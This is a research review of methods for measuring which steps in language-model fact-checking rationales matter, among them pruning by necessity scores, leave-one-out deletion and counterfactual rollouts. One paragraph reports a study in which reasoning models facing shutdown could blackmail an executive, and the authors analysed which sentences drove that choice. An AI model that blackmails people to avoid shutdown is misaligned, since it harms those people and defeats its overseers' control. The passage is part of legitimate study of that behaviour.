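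1. Check that the original reasoning gives the correct answer, and stop if it doesn't.
2. Take the steps in order, and write an alternative to the current one from the steps kept so far.
3. Generate $k$ continuations that avoid the meaning of the original step and of the steps after it.
4. Score each continuation with a *validation model*, and subtract the average score from 1 to get PNS.
5. Keep the step if its PNS is above a threshold α, and drop it otherwise.

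The paper gives no value for $k$ or α, although α largely determines how short the result is.

The algorithm handles overlapping steps well if the program enforces the rule in step 3. For example, leave-one-out scoring gave zero to both $e_1$ and $f$ (the tower opened for the World's Fair of 1889) in the rationale that contains both. When the program tests $e_1$, the continuations can't use the date from either step, so many of them fail and the program keeps $e_1$. When it tests $f$, $e_1$ is already in the text, so the continuations succeed and the program removes $f$.

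It is less clear whether the program enforces that rule. There are three ways to produce the continuations. In a *direct rollout*, the model continues from the earlier steps. In a *prompt-based rollout*, the prompt also includes an instruction to avoid the meaning of the current step. In an *external rollout*, a separate model writes the continuation. The published prompts for direct and external rollouts contain no instruction to avoid anything, and the prompt-based version rules out only the current step.

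Without a later filter, a model that has memorized the tower's date could fill it in whenever it was missing. $e_1$ and $f$ would then both score low, and the program could drop them. The model might still reach "false" from the remaining rationale, but that rationale would give a reader no reason to believe the verdict.

Yu, Wang and colleagues describe the outside model in external rollouts as the stronger one, but in their experiments DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning. The scores therefore show which steps V3 needs to succeed. Du and colleagues caution that the chance of success from a given point may differ between models. This dependence on the model could be useful for LonsRex, because if the student did the rewriting, a high score would mark a step that the student could not easily supply itself.

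The validation model checks whether a continuation is coherent and logical as well as whether its answer is right. This is sensible, but the score is no longer the quantity in the lemma, which depends only on the answers. If 40 of 100 continuations reach the right answer and the validation model rejects 15 of those for bad reasoning, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

### Results before and after pruning

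The table shows results for GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). Length is in words separated by spaces.

| Dataset | Reasoning by | Rollouts | Steps | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-72B | direct | 8.1 → 2.0 | 114 → 27 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B | external | 23.9 → 3.0 | 356 → 59 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3 | direct | 5.4 → 1.3 | 137 → 29 | 95.0% → 97.0% |
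| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | external | 6.7 → 3.2 | 452 → 135 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen-2.5-72B | direct | 3.7 → 3.0 | 109 → 90 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | QwQ-32B | external | 17.8 → 7.4 | 474 → 216 | 83.2% → 88.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek-V3 | direct | 6.2 → 2.5 | 191 → 70 | 83.0% → 85.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek-R1 | external | 7.6 → 3.1 | 368 → 168 | 87.1% → 94.9% |

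Prompt-based rollouts gave much the same results as direct ones. Pruning removed about three quarters of Qwen-2.5-72B's steps on GSM8K but only a fifth on CommonsenseQA, which is closer to fact-checking because it depends on general knowledge.

The gains in accuracy are harder to explain. As printed, the algorithm prunes only reasoning that already gives the right answer, and it never adds a step, so it can't correct a wrong answer. Perhaps the program had the model answer some questions again, or replaced failed reasoning with a successful rollout. It also uses the correct answer throughout, so the second accuracy figure doesn't show how well the method would do on new questions.

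Yu, Wang and colleagues also report that the average PNS of the steps rose after pruning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which judges rollouts only by whether the final answer is correct, found a rise from 0.41 to 0.88 on ten questions. Removing the lowest-scoring steps almost guarantees an increase, but one this large suggests that the model could do without many of the original steps.

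### Fine-tuning on pruned reasoning

A better test is whether pruned reasoning makes better training data. Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 pruned examples from mathematics, logic puzzles, exam questions and CommonsenseQA. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the unpruned versions. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average length of the model's reasoning in brackets:

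| Model | Test | No fine-tuning | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | CommonsenseQA | 37.6% (751) | 43.2% (1,271) | 47.2% (740) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 77.9% (332) | 83.4% (621) | 84.2% (328) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | CommonsenseQA | 41.3% (647) | 40.8% (612) | 47.2% (601) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K | 87.5% (716) | 86.1% (605) | 86.2% (395) |
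| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | CommonsenseQA | 72.4% (936) | 66.4% (950) | 72.9% (920) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | GSM8K | 92.6% (783) | 89.8% (567) | 92.4% (517) |

On GSM8K, the first model gained 6.3 points from the pruned examples and 5.5 from the unpruned control examples, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, not from pruning. On CommonsenseQA, all three models scored 4.0 to 6.5 points higher after training on pruned examples than on unpruned ones. The one clear reversal was on a set of 500 competition problems, where the first model scored 81.6% after training on unpruned examples and 78.2% after training on pruned ones.

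These results don't show that PNS caused the improvement, because people also checked every pruned example for sufficiency, necessity, conciseness and general quality. And there was no control that cut the same number of steps at random, so shorter examples might have helped regardless of which steps were cut.

### Guessing between two verdicts

A model that has lost an indispensable step may still get the answer right by guessing. This hardly matters when the answer is a number, because a random guess is almost never right. With two verdicts, it is right about half the time:

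| Type of answer | Chance of guessing right | PNS of an indispensable step |
|---|---|---|
| A number | about 0 | about 1 |
| One of five options | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Supported, refuted or not enough information | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Real or fake | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A PNS of 0.5 on a real-or-fake task can mean that the model does no better than chance without the step. A threshold chosen using math problems could drop such steps.

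Few models guess "fake" and "real" equally often. If a model answers "fake" 80% of the time when it lacks the information to decide, an indispensable step gets a PNS of 0.20 when the correct verdict is "fake" and 0.80 when it is "real". With α at 0.5, the program would delete the key step from every rationale for "fake" and keep it in every rationale for "real". Wang and colleagues found that strong reasoning models lean towards "fake", so this could easily happen with their data.

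One remedy is to divide PNS by the highest value it can reach given how often the model guesses correctly. If $g$ is the chance that the model gives the right verdict from the claim alone, the corrected score is $PNS/(1-g)$, which is 1 for an indispensable step whichever verdict the model favors without the reasoning. But when $g$ is close to 1, as it often would be for a famous claim like the one about the tower, the division also magnifies random error.

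The validation model can also help by rejecting lucky guesses. Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts end in the right verdict but only 10 give a sound reason for it. PNS is 0.50 based on answers alone and 0.90 with validation. However, a model without the real date may invent another, such as 1887, that also contradicts the claim. The validation model would catch this error only if it checked whether the date was correct.

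The PNS of $e_1$ also depends on the alternative step. If that step is a claim that records give 1899, the model will usually answer "true", and PNS will be close to 1. If it is a remark about the lack of a source, the model may guess, and PNS will be about 0.5. The formal definition requires an incorrect step, but the rollout prompts contain only an instruction to continue.

Random error is also largest when the two verdicts are equally likely. With ten rollouts, the standard error of a PNS near 0.5 is about 0.16, and with 100 it is 0.05. Leave-one-out scoring has no such sampling error because the program reads the verdict's probability directly.

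### Counterfactual importance

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also used rollouts, but their method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and generated 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence.

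To score a sentence $S_i$, they compare the answers from rollouts that keep it with the answers from rollouts in which the model writes some other sentence, $T_i$, in its place. If $T_i$ means the same as $S_i$, the comparison reveals little. So they turn both sentences into embeddings and keep only the rollouts in which the two are less similar than a cutoff, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. The *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is

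$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer without the sentence and $A_{S_i}$ the answer with it. $D_{KL}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If 60% of rollouts end in "false" without $e_1$ and 90% with it, the divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31.

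Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and revisited earlier work, scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and forced an immediate answer, as in the early-exit tests, calculations changed the answer most, because an early exit leaves out the effect a plan has through the calculations it leads to.

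In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning was leading to 20, which is wrong. In the thirteenth sentence it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share of rollouts reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. This increase did not appear when the model was forced to answer at that point.

Fact-checking rationales might show the same pattern, though Bogdan and colleagues tested only mathematics. "I should check the completion date" could score higher than "Records give 1889", because a model that writes the first sentence will nearly always go on to state the date. The plan would then affect the outcome more, even though only the date would give readers a reason they could use.

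The formula has two weaknesses for fact-checking. First, divergence doesn't show which way a step moves the verdict. If half the rollouts end in "false" without a step, the score is 0.51 whether the step raises that share to 90% or lowers it to 10%. Second, when a fact is well known, the model usually restates it after the step is removed, which leaves few rollouts to compare. If the model writes 1889 again in 95 of 100 rollouts, only five remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten are unreliable.

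Du and colleagues account for direction with the *advantage*, a measure from reinforcement learning. It is the share of rollouts that reach the chosen answer when started just after the step, minus the share when started just before it. In a geometry problem, a sentence that questioned the position of one point raised the share from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, while a similar-sounding sentence earlier in the same solution had no effect.

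The advantage includes rollouts that repeat the step, so a step the model would always write has an advantage of zero even when the answer logically depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of working out part of a logical expression, which a strong model would do correctly every time. They don't consider the zero a flaw, because the step didn't raise the model's chance of success. But a zero advantage would be a poor reason to delete the step from a rationale meant for readers.

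### When the removed idea comes back

Filtering out similar replacements only affects the next sentence, so the model can still mention 1889 two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how hard it is to keep an idea out. Their program resamples from the sentence's position and finds the closest match to that sentence in the new text. If the match is above a similarity cutoff, the program resamples again from the match's position. The sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning.

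They then calculate *counterfactual++ importance*, using only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

To compare the methods, suppose that 60% of the rollouts for the tower claim restore 1889 in the next sentence, 20% restore it later, and 20% never mention it. As before, "false" wins 90% of the time with the date and 60% without it:

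| Rollouts compared with those that keep $e_1$ | Share ending in "false" | Fall from 0.90 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (as in the advantage) | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Next sentence differs (*Thought Anchors*) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Date never returns (*Thought Branches*) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The same step looks trivial or important depending on which rollouts count.

Macar and colleagues tried the method on four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI assistant faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence. When they required the removed idea to stay absent, sentences stating plans stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had a divergence of only about 0.001–0.003, so they had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail.

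The similarity test would need to change for fact-checking. "Records give 1889" and "Records give 1899" probably have very similar embeddings because they use nearly the same words, but one refutes the claim and the other supports it. A sentence that gives the right date by referring to the World's Fair might be counted as a new idea because its wording is quite different. It would be better to compare the steps' findings.

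Keeping only the rollouts that never mention an idea can also bias the result, because those rollouts may be unusual in other ways. A model might leave out the date because it has already found another error or is about to stop checking the claim. The verdict could then differ for reasons unrelated to the date.

Macar and colleagues also compared sentences that a model generated from the same context with sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere. In the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario, the outside sentences had small, inconsistent effects, while the model's own had larger ones. In mathematics, handwritten sentences were at least as effective as the model's own at changing its immediate plan. Tests that insert artificial errors, such as the True-Thinking Score, may therefore understate the importance of some steps when the task involves a decision.

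In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, closer to a binary verdict, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. Because the answer was either yes or no, they could replace divergence with the change in the share of "yes" decisions, which also shows the direction of a sentence's effect. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised that share by up to 7.5 percentage points, probably because it distinguished an interview from a job offer. For one applicant, the remark that he was bilingual lowered the share by 5.9 points.

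This experiment also shows how rewriting deals with answer leakage. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. A line like "Verdict: Fake" can score highly under deletion but would score close to zero under rewriting, because the model would write it again.

### What rewriting costs

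Take a rationale with ten steps of equal length. Leave-one-out scoring needs 11 forward passes and no new text. For rewriting, assume that the rationale has 680 tokens, about the average for LonsRex-4B, and that new endings are as long as the old ones:

| Method | Model calls | Tokens of new reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0 |
| PNS, 10 continuations per step | 211 | 31,000 |
| Advantage, 50 rollouts per starting point | 550 | 187,000 |
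| Counterfactual importance, 100 rollouts per starting point | 1,100 | 374,000 |

The PNS figure consists of one check of the original reasoning, ten alternative steps, 100 continuations and 100 validations. The advantage and counterfactual importance each use 11 starting points, because the rollouts that start after one step are also the comparison for the next step. *Thought Branches* requires more rollouts each time a removed idea reappears.

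Counting calls understates the difference, because a model can read a whole text in one pass but has to write one token at a time. For the 598,000 correct rationales behind LonsRex, PNS with ten continuations per step would take about 126 million calls and 19 billion tokens of new reasoning, while leave-one-out would take 6.6 million forward passes.

In the job-applicant experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 rationales for each version of a résumé, but made only one rollout from each sentence and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Wang and colleagues already sort verification steps into groups, so the same approach could estimate how much a kind of check, such as checking dates, usually affects the verdict. It would take 11 rollouts for a ten-step rationale, but would not give a reliable score for any single step.

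## What do the scores show about rationales written by language models?

Before building LonsRex, Wang and colleagues used leave-one-out scores to examine rationales written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored each step against the verdict that came with the rationale, whether or not that verdict was right.

In rationales with a correct verdict, an average of 42.85% of steps had a negative Δ, meaning that deleting the step made the verdict more probable. Most contributions were close to zero. In rationales with an incorrect verdict, 41.55% of steps had a negative Δ.

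Wang and colleagues conclude from the first figure that correct rationales contain many useless or harmful steps. They conclude from the second that incorrect rationales contain some useful steps, because with only two labels, a step that counts against the wrong verdict supports the right one.

But the two figures are only 1.3 points apart, so the share of negative steps is almost useless for predicting whether a verdict is correct. Both figures are also close to what noise alone could produce. Suppose 15% of the steps clearly support the verdict and the other 85% have no effect, so their tiny Δ values fall above or below zero at random. Then 42.5% of all steps would have a negative Δ, even though none did any harm. Some real steps are surely harmful, but counting negative values can't show how many.

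### True steps with negative scores

A step can also have a negative Δ because it fairly acknowledges an accurate detail, as $e_2$ does by confirming that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If a fake article has nine accurate details and one false one, a careful rationale might confirm the nine and refute the tenth. The nine confirmations could all have a negative Δ, and the measure that Wang and colleagues use would then class 90% of the steps as unnecessary. A reader might still want these confirmations, since they show which parts of the article to trust. If the article were entirely accurate, the same nine steps would support the verdict "real" and have a positive Δ.

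Rationales for "fake" should therefore contain more negative steps than rationales for "real", even if they are equally good. Wang and colleagues compare correct rationales with incorrect ones, but they do not test this prediction by comparing rationales for the two verdicts.

### How few steps are enough?

About 2.8% of the correct rationales reached the sufficiency threshold with two steps, and about 12.9% reached it within four. Wang and colleagues contrast this with how few facts people need to spot a falsehood, and conclude that few rationales are sufficient.

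Both figures are hard to interpret because the threshold, as printed, requires the selected steps to do slightly better than the full rationale. If the full rationale gives the verdict a probability of 0.999, four steps that give 0.998 fail. With a 1% tolerance on the probability itself, anything above about 0.989 would pass, and the share of sufficient rationales could be much higher. The comparison with people applies only to fake claims, since verifying a true claim requires checking every part of it.

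Even so, a pass rate of 12.9% is surprisingly low given how many steps had a negative Δ. For example, a twelve-step rationale might have five steps with a Δ of −0.01, three with a Δ of 0.01, and four with larger positive values. If the effects added up, keeping only the best four would raise the verdict's log-probability by 0.02, enough to pass in most cases. The low pass rate suggests that steps which look useless one at a time often matter together. They may overlap, or the text may become hard to follow once most of it is removed.

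### Over-verification

Wang and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, with reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. The reasoning models generally wrote many more verification steps and caught a larger share of fake claims (higher recall). Wang and colleagues call this pattern *over-verification*.

Wang and colleagues' main example of a reasoning model is gpt-oss-120b. For the coral reef article, it wrote 1,048 tokens, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B wrote 534. The rationales from gpt-oss-120b also had a much higher share of negative steps than those from Qwen3-235B, an instruction-tuned model that they treat as similar in size. In nearly half of gpt-oss-120b's rationales, almost every step had a negative Δ.

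High recall for fake claims is easy to achieve by calling everything fake, so it has to be read alongside the share of real claims that a model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues don't list these shares for each dataset, but they follow from the accuracy, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) and the number of real and fake items. With a plain prompt, they are:

| Dataset | Fake items caught, gpt-oss-120b | Fake items caught, Qwen3-235B | Real items called fake, gpt-oss-120b | Real items called fake, Qwen3-235B |
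|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 85% | 69% | 69% | 39% |
| PolitiFact++ | 85% | 80% | 56% | 12% |
| MultiDis | 94% | 95% | 41% | 14% |
| EUDisinfo | 70% | 83% | 39% | 28% |

gpt-oss-120b called more real items fake on all four datasets. But it caught clearly more fakes only on GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, and on EUDisinfo it caught fewer. A lean towards "fake" can't explain the EUDisinfo result, because it should raise both shares. On that dataset, gpt-oss-120b was simply worse at telling real from fake.

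### Does the number of steps cause the bias?

Wang and colleagues blame the tendency for one suspicious step to decide the verdict. If each check wrongly flags an error 5% of the time, true claims will be misjudged 23% of the time with five independent checks and 64% of the time with twenty.

The decision rule matters as much as the number of checks. If the model needed two alarms before answering "fake", it would misjudge only 2% of true claims with five checks and 26% with twenty. It would also miss fake claims whose single error only one check can find.

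Under this model, if two language models have the same false-alarm rate per check, the ratio of their numbers of checks equals the ratio of the logarithms of the shares of real items they accept. In the table, gpt-oss-120b accepted 44% of real items on PolitiFact++ and Qwen3-235B accepted 88%, so gpt-oss-120b would have to make about six times as many checks. On EUDisinfo it would have to make only about 1.5 times as many. The number of checks is unlikely to vary that much between datasets, so gpt-oss-120b is probably also more likely to find individual details suspicious.

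Changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed gives a cleaner test, but the results conflict. On MultiDis, asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct to reason step by step raised the share of fakes it caught from 40% to 99%, and the share of real items it called fake from 15% to 55%. Over-verification would produce both increases. But on GossipCop++, the same request made Qwen3-235B answer "fake" less often. The share of fakes it caught fell from 69% to 50%, and the share of real items it called fake fell from 39% to 24%.

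Other results in the paper contradict its claim that stronger models, and reasoning models in particular, "always" over-verify. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, labeled only 9% of real GossipCop++ items fake and missed 60% of the fakes. gpt-oss-20b labeled 77% of the real items fake, showing more bias than the larger and stronger gpt-oss-120b.

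Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, provide an independent comparison. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into user requests, ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one. The table compares each model with its reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and on:

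| Model | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% → 77.3% | 59.7% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% → 74.1% | 63.3% → 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% → 75.1% | 45.1% → 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% |

Reasoning helped all six models reject false claims. It made the two Qwen models somewhat less accurate on true claims, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both. Part of that improvement may come from fewer neutral answers, which always counted as wrong. Most of the requests also assumed that the claim was true, which may have offset any lean towards "fake". Still, the results are evidence against the idea that reasoning always biases models against true claims.

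In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tracked how the probability of a verdict changed as models reasoned. The models had to detect unsafe text and, in a task close to fact-checking, answers that a source doesn't support. In one false alarm, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned about a harmless request. The average probability over many false alarms also rose steadily towards certainty. This average exaggerates the pattern, because only cases that end with a high probability count as false alarms. Across all cases, reasoning made the models more accurate.

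The problem may also lie in how models reason rather than how much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, reports that models often overanalyse or backtrack from their first line of reasoning, whatever its length. *MisSpans* (2026) gives an example from a task where models compare real and fake headlines. The real headline reported that a company had gone bankrupt, and the fake one that it was creating a thriving job market. DeepSeek-Reasoner's output identified the contradiction but then settled on the label "No mention", because the real headline didn't discuss jobs.

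### When every step seems to hurt

Steps that fairly confirm part of a claim could explain some of gpt-oss-120b's high share of negative steps, since the model answers "fake" so often. But they can't explain rationales in which nearly every step has a negative Δ, because the step where the model found the supposed error should have a positive Δ.

The scoring model may have given the verdict a higher probability before it read the rationale, with each step then lowering that probability a little. This would be over-verification in a literal sense. Alternatively, shortening the text may raise the verdict's probability slightly, regardless of the deleted step's content. The scoring model may also respond oddly to text by a model from another family. If it was again a Qwen model, Qwen3-235B's style would have been more familiar to it than gpt-oss-120b's.

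Wang and colleagues do not report either of two simple checks that would help separate these explanations. The first measures the verdict's probability given only the claim. The second replaces a step with a neutral sentence of the same length instead of deleting it.

### What models know from the claim alone

The claim-only probability matters for ordinary rationales too. If the scoring model gives the verdict a probability of 0.98 from the claim alone and 0.99 with the full rationale, the rationale adds only 0.010 to the log-probability. If the effects of its steps are additive, ten steps contribute an average of 0.001 each, which is small enough that rounding could change the sign of some scores.

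*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) shows on nine datasets that models can judge many claims without being given evidence. The metric is ROC-AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0% without retrieval. Three models with eight billion parameters or fewer averaged 72.0% without retrieval and 77.5% with web search results.

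The smaller models could reason before giving that score, so it is not a pure claim-only baseline. But using only the probability they assigned to the claim's wording, with no reasoning, gave 68.8%. This worked better for popular subjects than for obscure ones. A low Δ may therefore partly reflect how famous the subject is, as with the Eiffel Tower.

Real-world claims can be much harder. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports accuracies of 52.0% for Qwen3-4B and 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence, and 76.4% for a system that used web evidence. The LonsRex scoring model is from the same family as Qwen3-4B and has as many parameters, so it probably can't give the right verdict on many real-world claims without evidence, though it could still assign a high probability to a wrong one.

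Models can remain confident from memory even when they are given evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. Llama-3.1-8B with conventional fine-tuning was 96% accurate on FEVER. It lost only about 11% of that accuracy after the first deletion, and the later deletions hardly changed it. Without fine-tuning, the same model lost 44% after the first deletion and 68% by the fourth.

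Repeated facts in the remaining sentences are unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned model was still so accurate after four rounds of deletion. Some facts may have been repeated, because FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle a claim and not every relevant sentence. Deng and colleagues deleted evidence, not verification steps, but steps that quote the evidence would probably also have near-zero Δ values for a model this insensitive to it. Fine-tuning can also make a model sensitive to missing evidence. When Deng and colleagues trained the model to answer "not enough information" once the evidence was gone, it lost 99% of its FEVER accuracy after the first deletion.

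### How many checks does a claim need?

A rationale can have many unnecessary steps simply because the claim was easy to check. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied what kinds of reasoning nine datasets require. They gave GPT-4o-mini 30,400 claims, each with a document, and had it reason step by step. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces that ended in the right label and identified six kinds of reasoning by manually reviewing 1,000 of them.

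Direct matching, where the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim, was by far the most common type of reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch count 27,988 instances of it, which is more than the number of traces, so some traces must count more than once and the figure can't be converted into a percentage of traces. Step-by-step verification, their term for checking a procedure or sequence such as the stages of a recipe, made up at most about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. Because the term is this narrow, the low figure doesn't show that models seldom write their reasoning in steps.

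If one passage settles a claim, the step that quotes it can be sufficient alone, and any other steps will look unnecessary. But the datasets differ widely. About half the cases in AggreFact-CNN required combining several pieces of information, while more than 70% of those in FactCheck-GPT involved noticing that the document lacked the necessary information. The articles Wang and colleagues used often make many separate assertions, and their models had no document to match these assertions against, so longer rationales are partly to be expected.

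Rao and Callison-Burch also found something like over-verification in a verifier with only one billion parameters, which they trained on the traces. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from requiring the document to state every part of a claim explicitly. For example, it rejected a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. On the nine general datasets, however, its most common mistake was accepting a claim because the wording resembled the document's.

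## Do the scores show how the model reached its verdict?

A step's contribution, Δ, measures how that step affects the scoring model. If another model wrote the rationale, Δ may have little to do with how that model reached its verdict.

Wang and colleagues seem to have scored rationales with a different model from the ones that wrote them, which were Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They never name the scoring model, but their formulas use θ for both the small model they fine-tune and the "off-the-shelf" model that supplies the probabilities. Both descriptions fit if they scored the rationales with the small model before fine-tuning it. They also link the Δ values in their preliminary analysis to the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so they almost certainly used that model for scoring there.

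Wang and colleagues may have scored the rationales once and reused the results for the other two students, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma2-2B-it, since they describe a single selection of 200,000 rationales for models of different sizes. If so, the scores would not describe the generators or Gemma, which comes from a different model family.

Suppose a claim gives the wrong completion date for a little-known bridge. The generator learned the correct date in training, but the smaller scoring model did not. The generator gives "false" a probability of 0.97 from the claim alone and 0.99 after writing down the date, so the step adds 0.02 to its log-probability. The scoring model's probability for "false" rises from 0.55 to 0.90 when it reads the step, a log-probability gain of 0.49. The larger gain accurately measures the step's effect on the scoring model, but the generator already strongly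 favored "false" before writing the step.

The mismatch can also give a Δ near zero to steps that the generator depended on. For example, a generator may need several steps to interpret a statistic, while the scoring model rates "fake" as the more likely verdict from the article alone.

The obvious remedy is to score each rationale with the model that wrote it. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, so a forward pass takes roughly five or six times as much compute as with a four-billion-parameter student. Researchers could also score a few thousand rationales with both models and check how well the scores agree. Liu and colleagues found high agreement between large and small models, but for source passages, not for rationales.

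Even if the generator does the scoring, Δ can come from something other than the reason a step gives. The step may state the verdict, or removing it may leave a gap that disrupts the model's prediction.

### Steps that state the verdict

LonsRex-4B's coral reef rationale has answer leakage in its "Verdict: Real" lines and again in its conclusion, where the model writes that the message has no exaggerations or fabrications before giving the final answer. The model learned to write rationales from the selected ones, so many of those probably contain similar lines. Wang and colleagues discard rationales that have the wrong verdict, lack a verdict in the required format, exceed 4,096 tokens, contain strange characters or repeat themselves. None of these filters discards a rationale for stating its verdict halfway through.

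A step that states the verdict can hide the contribution of a real reason. Suppose we add a fifth step, "So the claim is false", to the four-step Eiffel Tower rationale, and the probability of "false" rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Deleting $e_1$ (records give 1889) might then lower the probability only to 0.93. The Δ of $e_1$ would fall from 0.405 to 0.021, and the new step would rank first with a Δ of 0.054.

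Leakage inside a step has the opposite effect. If $e_1$ becomes "Records give 1889. Verdict: False", deleting it removes the reason and the label together. A researcher can separate them by first deleting only the reason:

| Text kept from the step | P("false") | Fall in log-probability from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and label | 0.90 | – |
| Label only | 0.84 | 0.069 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.336 |

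The two falls add up to 0.405, and the label accounts for 83% of that. But the split depends on the order of deletion. If the reason without the label gives 0.88, deleting the label first produces a fall of only 0.022, and deleting the reason afterwards produces a fall of 0.383. The label and the reason overlap, so it makes sense to report both orders.

A program could instead remove every statement of the verdict before scoring. Garcia's experiment with the answer line shows how much difference this can make in mathematics. In a fact-check, it is harder to decide what counts as stating the verdict. The program can remove "Verdict: Real" and "Verdict: Accurate", but "1889 contradicts the date in the claim" gives a reason and nearly gives the verdict too. Removing it would leave the reader with a date and no comparison.

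A step that states the answer may also determine it. In a study of mathematical reasoning, Du and colleagues sorted steps by type and used rollouts to find which ones changed the chance of reaching the final answer. In Qwen3-1.7B's wrong solutions, steps that stated the answer were the most likely to have this effect. They suggest that, with thinking mode off, the model often made up its wrong answer at the end. In a fact-check, a final "so this is fake" that doesn't follow from the earlier checks would be worth keeping in the analysis, because it shows where the rationale stops explaining the verdict.

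### When the gap changes the verdict

A scoring model's training data rarely includes rationales with a missing step. Deleting a step may lower the model's confidence because the text looks damaged, which would give almost any deleted step a positive Δ. Deletion may instead raise confidence because the text is shorter.

A placebo test would give a rough estimate of how much the edit itself affects the score. A researcher would add a harmless sentence, such as "The claim is one sentence long", to many rationales and then delete it. If the deletion lowers the verdict's log-probability by 0.03 on average, that drop is probably due to the edit. Subtracting 0.03 from the tower scores would change the Δ of $e_3$ (the sentence names no source) from 0.022 to −0.008, which changes how LonsRex counts the step. The correction would still be too small for a step that later steps refer to, since nothing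 refers to the placebo.

*LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to rely more on their stated reasoning, uses the same log-probability difference as Δ but replaces the step with a counterfactual statement instead of removing it, so the number of steps stays the same. The replacements come from a collection of arithmetic equations and facts from the database Wikidata, grouped by topic. However, like a corrupted step, the new statement can add a reason for another verdict. Averaging over several replacements would reduce the influence of any one of them.

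The choice of filler matters even when the filler has no meaning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced whole rationales with a single "..." because their earlier work found this more reliable than repeating the filler many times.

A researcher could also fine-tune the scoring model on rationales with random steps missing. That would make the scores less sensitive to damaged text, but they would then describe the fine-tuned model, not the original. Rollouts avoid the gap but require the extra computation described earlier.

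### Influences that the rationale leaves out

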